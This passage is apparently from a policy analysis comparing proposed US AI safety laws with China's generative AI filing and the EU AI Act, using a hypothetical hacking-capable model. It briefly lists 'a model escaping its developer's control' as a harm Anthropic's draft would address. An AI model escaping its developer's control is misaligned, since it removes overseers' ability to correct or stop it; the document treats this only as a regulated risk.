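Warner's own bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require developers to give the NSA a model at least 21 days before release. They would not need the NSA's approval or have to fix any problems it found, as King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* points out. Developers would have to hand over the model's weights, and those that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.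 For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum fine is about 7 per cent of a day's revenue, so a company in a hurry to release a model might decide to pay it.

The U.S. Senate bill text (2026) covers models that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, including models that someone could modify to pose such a risk. It would therefore cover an open-weight model that is harmless until a user removes its refusals.

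*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would leave most of the checking to private auditors. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the Commerce Department would license the auditors, not the models. The auditors would assess developers that had, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to correct it.

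The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it. This keeps the rules from gradually expanding to small developers, but as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may increasingly fall below the threshold.

In October Anthropic confirmed it was circulating its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, called the draft "pretty reasonable"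 but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The September Senate draft would place developers under a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could ask them to prove they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block a release. Stan reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

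Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat, would go much further by requiring every AI company to hold a public charter, much as a national bank does (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Companies would need reapproval every ten years, and they would need federal approval for each high-risk system before release.

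The EU's AI Act, which is already in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold low enough to include the largest Chinese models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, possibly months before release. It must also test the model and reduce the risks, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall it.

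The table compares the Chinese filing with six of these instruments. Nobody has published the Senate draft, so its column relies on press accounts.

| | Chinese generative AI filing | US order of 2 June | American AI Security Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | Jayapal's charter framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | CAC and its local offices | NSA and other agencies | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Disputed | Registered outside evaluators | Federal testing under a new authority | European Commission |
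| Models | Public services in mainland China built on a company's own or modified model | Those above a classified threshold | "Covered" foundation models | The most advanced | The largest developers' models | "High-risk" systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Risks | 31, with most emphasis on politics | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear ones | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Systemic risks and public harm | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
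| Deadline | No guaranteed one | Up to 30 days of access | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Not reported | 72 hours to report an imminent danger | Not reported | Two weeks for the developer to notify |
| If someone misses it | The company keeps waiting | The developer may go ahead | The developer may deploy | Not reported | The release can go ahead | Not reported | The developer risks a fine |
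| Who can block release | CAC | Nobody, under the order | NSA, through its recommendations | The government | A federal judge | The federal government | European Commission |
| Appeal | Uncertain | No new right to sue | No special route reported | Federal court | A judge decides before any block | Not reported | EU courts |
| What is public | Approved services | No results; the benchmark is classified | No duty reported | Not reported | Safety plans and model reports | Not reported | List of systemic-risk models |
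| Status, early December 2026 | In force | In force | In House committees | No agreed bill | Private draft | Outline, not introduced | In force |

### After the midterms

The American bills in this comparison will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The Senate talks had already stalled before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Republican chairman Ted Cruz as saying any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In November he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

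Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, his administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act should have an advantage. But Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and would leave stricter state laws in place.

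Maria Cantwell, who is likely to succeed Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, presented her own principles on 7 October in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). They include enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release.

### One model under two systems

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks.

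In China, a chatbot's developer goes through the full generative AI filing. If the chatbot describes the Tiananmen Square protests in a way officials don't accept, they ask for more fine-tuning and test it again. But the published tests don't measure hacking ability. A chatbot that is good at hacking could pass if its political answers were acceptable, unless an official happened to notice this ability or another part of the government intervened. The developer also can't find out in advance when approval will come, and the date could vary by months.

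Under the American AI Security Act, the developer would give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this as full access. The NSA would test for the ability that the Chinese tests miss. If the review period began on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March, or 30 April with the extension.

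The NSA might recommend in mid-April that the developer block attacks on live systems and offer the full version only to vetted security companies. The developer could make those changes and launch in May. If the NSA had not finished its review by 30 April, the developer could launch the model unchanged, regardless of its hacking ability.

The developer would be in more trouble if it received a recommendation it couldn't carry out. The NSA might ask for proof that no user could ever get around the safeguards, which no developer can give. The deadline protects a company if the NSA doesn't respond, but the NSA could still make an impossible demand, and a nervous official might well make one on day 59 rather than let the model through.

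Someone would also have to decide whether the developer had done enough. If the NSA decided, it and the developer could go through repeated rounds of corrections, much as companies do in China. The developer would need another review before deploying a substantially modified version. The act ties its review to deployment, so neither system would have required a review before the developer tested the model's hacking skills in February.

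### How close each proposal comes to China's filing

Jayapal's framework most resembles the Chinese filing in legal form. It is closer to an ordinary licence than the filing is, because the law would explicitly require approval for high-risk systems. It also requires a company to get permission to exist, which the filing does not.

Turner Loesel's warning about political demands applies best to this proposal, because a company that needs a vote in Congress has a strong reason to please politicians. The framework would also put union representatives on company boards and stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. These rules have little to do with whether a model is dangerous, though there may be good arguments for them. Like China's review, this one would have broad aims from the start rather than acquiring them over time.

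Like China's filing requirement, the American AI Security Act would let an agency hold a model back during review, but for no more than 60 days, even if the review is unfinished. The Senate draft also includes a power to block releases, but press accounts don't make clear whether officials would examine every advanced model in advance. If they stepped in only when something alarmed them, the power would be closer to a product recall.

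Warner's bill and the June order resemble the Chinese filing only in timing. Officials would see a model before the public did but could not refuse its release. Cantwell's principles could lead to either this kind of review or an approval requirement like China's, depending on whether a model that fails its audit could still be released.

Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act differ greatly from the Chinese system because they place their main duties on the developer, which can normally release a model without waiting for an official decision. But the EU's list of risks is much wider than the American ones. It includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so European officials have more room to argue about what a model says.

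### What each safeguard gives up

A law can fix delay more easily than the other problems with China's approval system. The American AI Security Act does so by allowing a model's release if the government hasn't finished its review within 60 days, but an overworked agency would then let models through untested. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which six models came out. If each had needed the full 60 days, the NSA would have had about four under review at once, and one could have been released untested because the testers were busy with another.

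A developer might also benefit from answering the NSA's questions slowly. Regulators could prevent this by pausing the review period until the answers arrived, but an agency could also use that power to delay the review.

The EU avoids the delay by letting developers release first. This is reasonable for an online chatbot, which the company can switch off if the Commission orders a withdrawal, but much riskier for open weights, which nobody can recall. The FRONTIER Act at least treats publishing a model's weights as a possible substantial modification, which would call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

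Secrecy is harder to remove when the reviewer is an intelligence agency. The NSA has the clearances that Gottheimer wants, but it rarely explains its decisions in public. It also breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, so it could use early access to a model that finds software flaws for its own operations. A law could still require the agency to publish basic statistics on its reviews.

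Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act rely more than China's rules do on developers to inform the public, because they would require developers to publish their safety plans. Outsiders could then see whether a company had kept its promises, but they would depend mostly on the company's own account.

Outside evaluators would reduce officials' discretion, since the regulator would no longer do the testing. However, Anthropic's draft would let a company pay its own evaluator if the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The evaluator would still have a reason to please the company, because it would want to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke an auditor's licence is a better incentive, although it works only after something has gone wrong. Using outside evaluators would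 also deprive officials of the testing experience that Matt Sheehan thinks made Chinese regulators more reasonable.

Anthropic's draft limits the government's discretion most tightly. Before halting a model, the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger that more than 50 people would be killed or badly hurt, or that damage would exceed $1 billion, according to Business Today. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. No official could halt a model without a judge's approval, which would apparently rule out another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the company would itself be subject to the law.

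These limits would leave the government little room for precaution. Chemical weapons are not on the list. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI laboratories caused as much damage as the draft requires. Tests for dangerous abilities often give uncertain results, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4, and a judge would probably want firmer evidence before halting a model. The Commerce Department would have to show that a billion-dollar attack was foreseeable and imminent to stop the hacking model in the example. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could recommend restrictions on much weaker evidence, and the developer would generally have to adopt them before launch.
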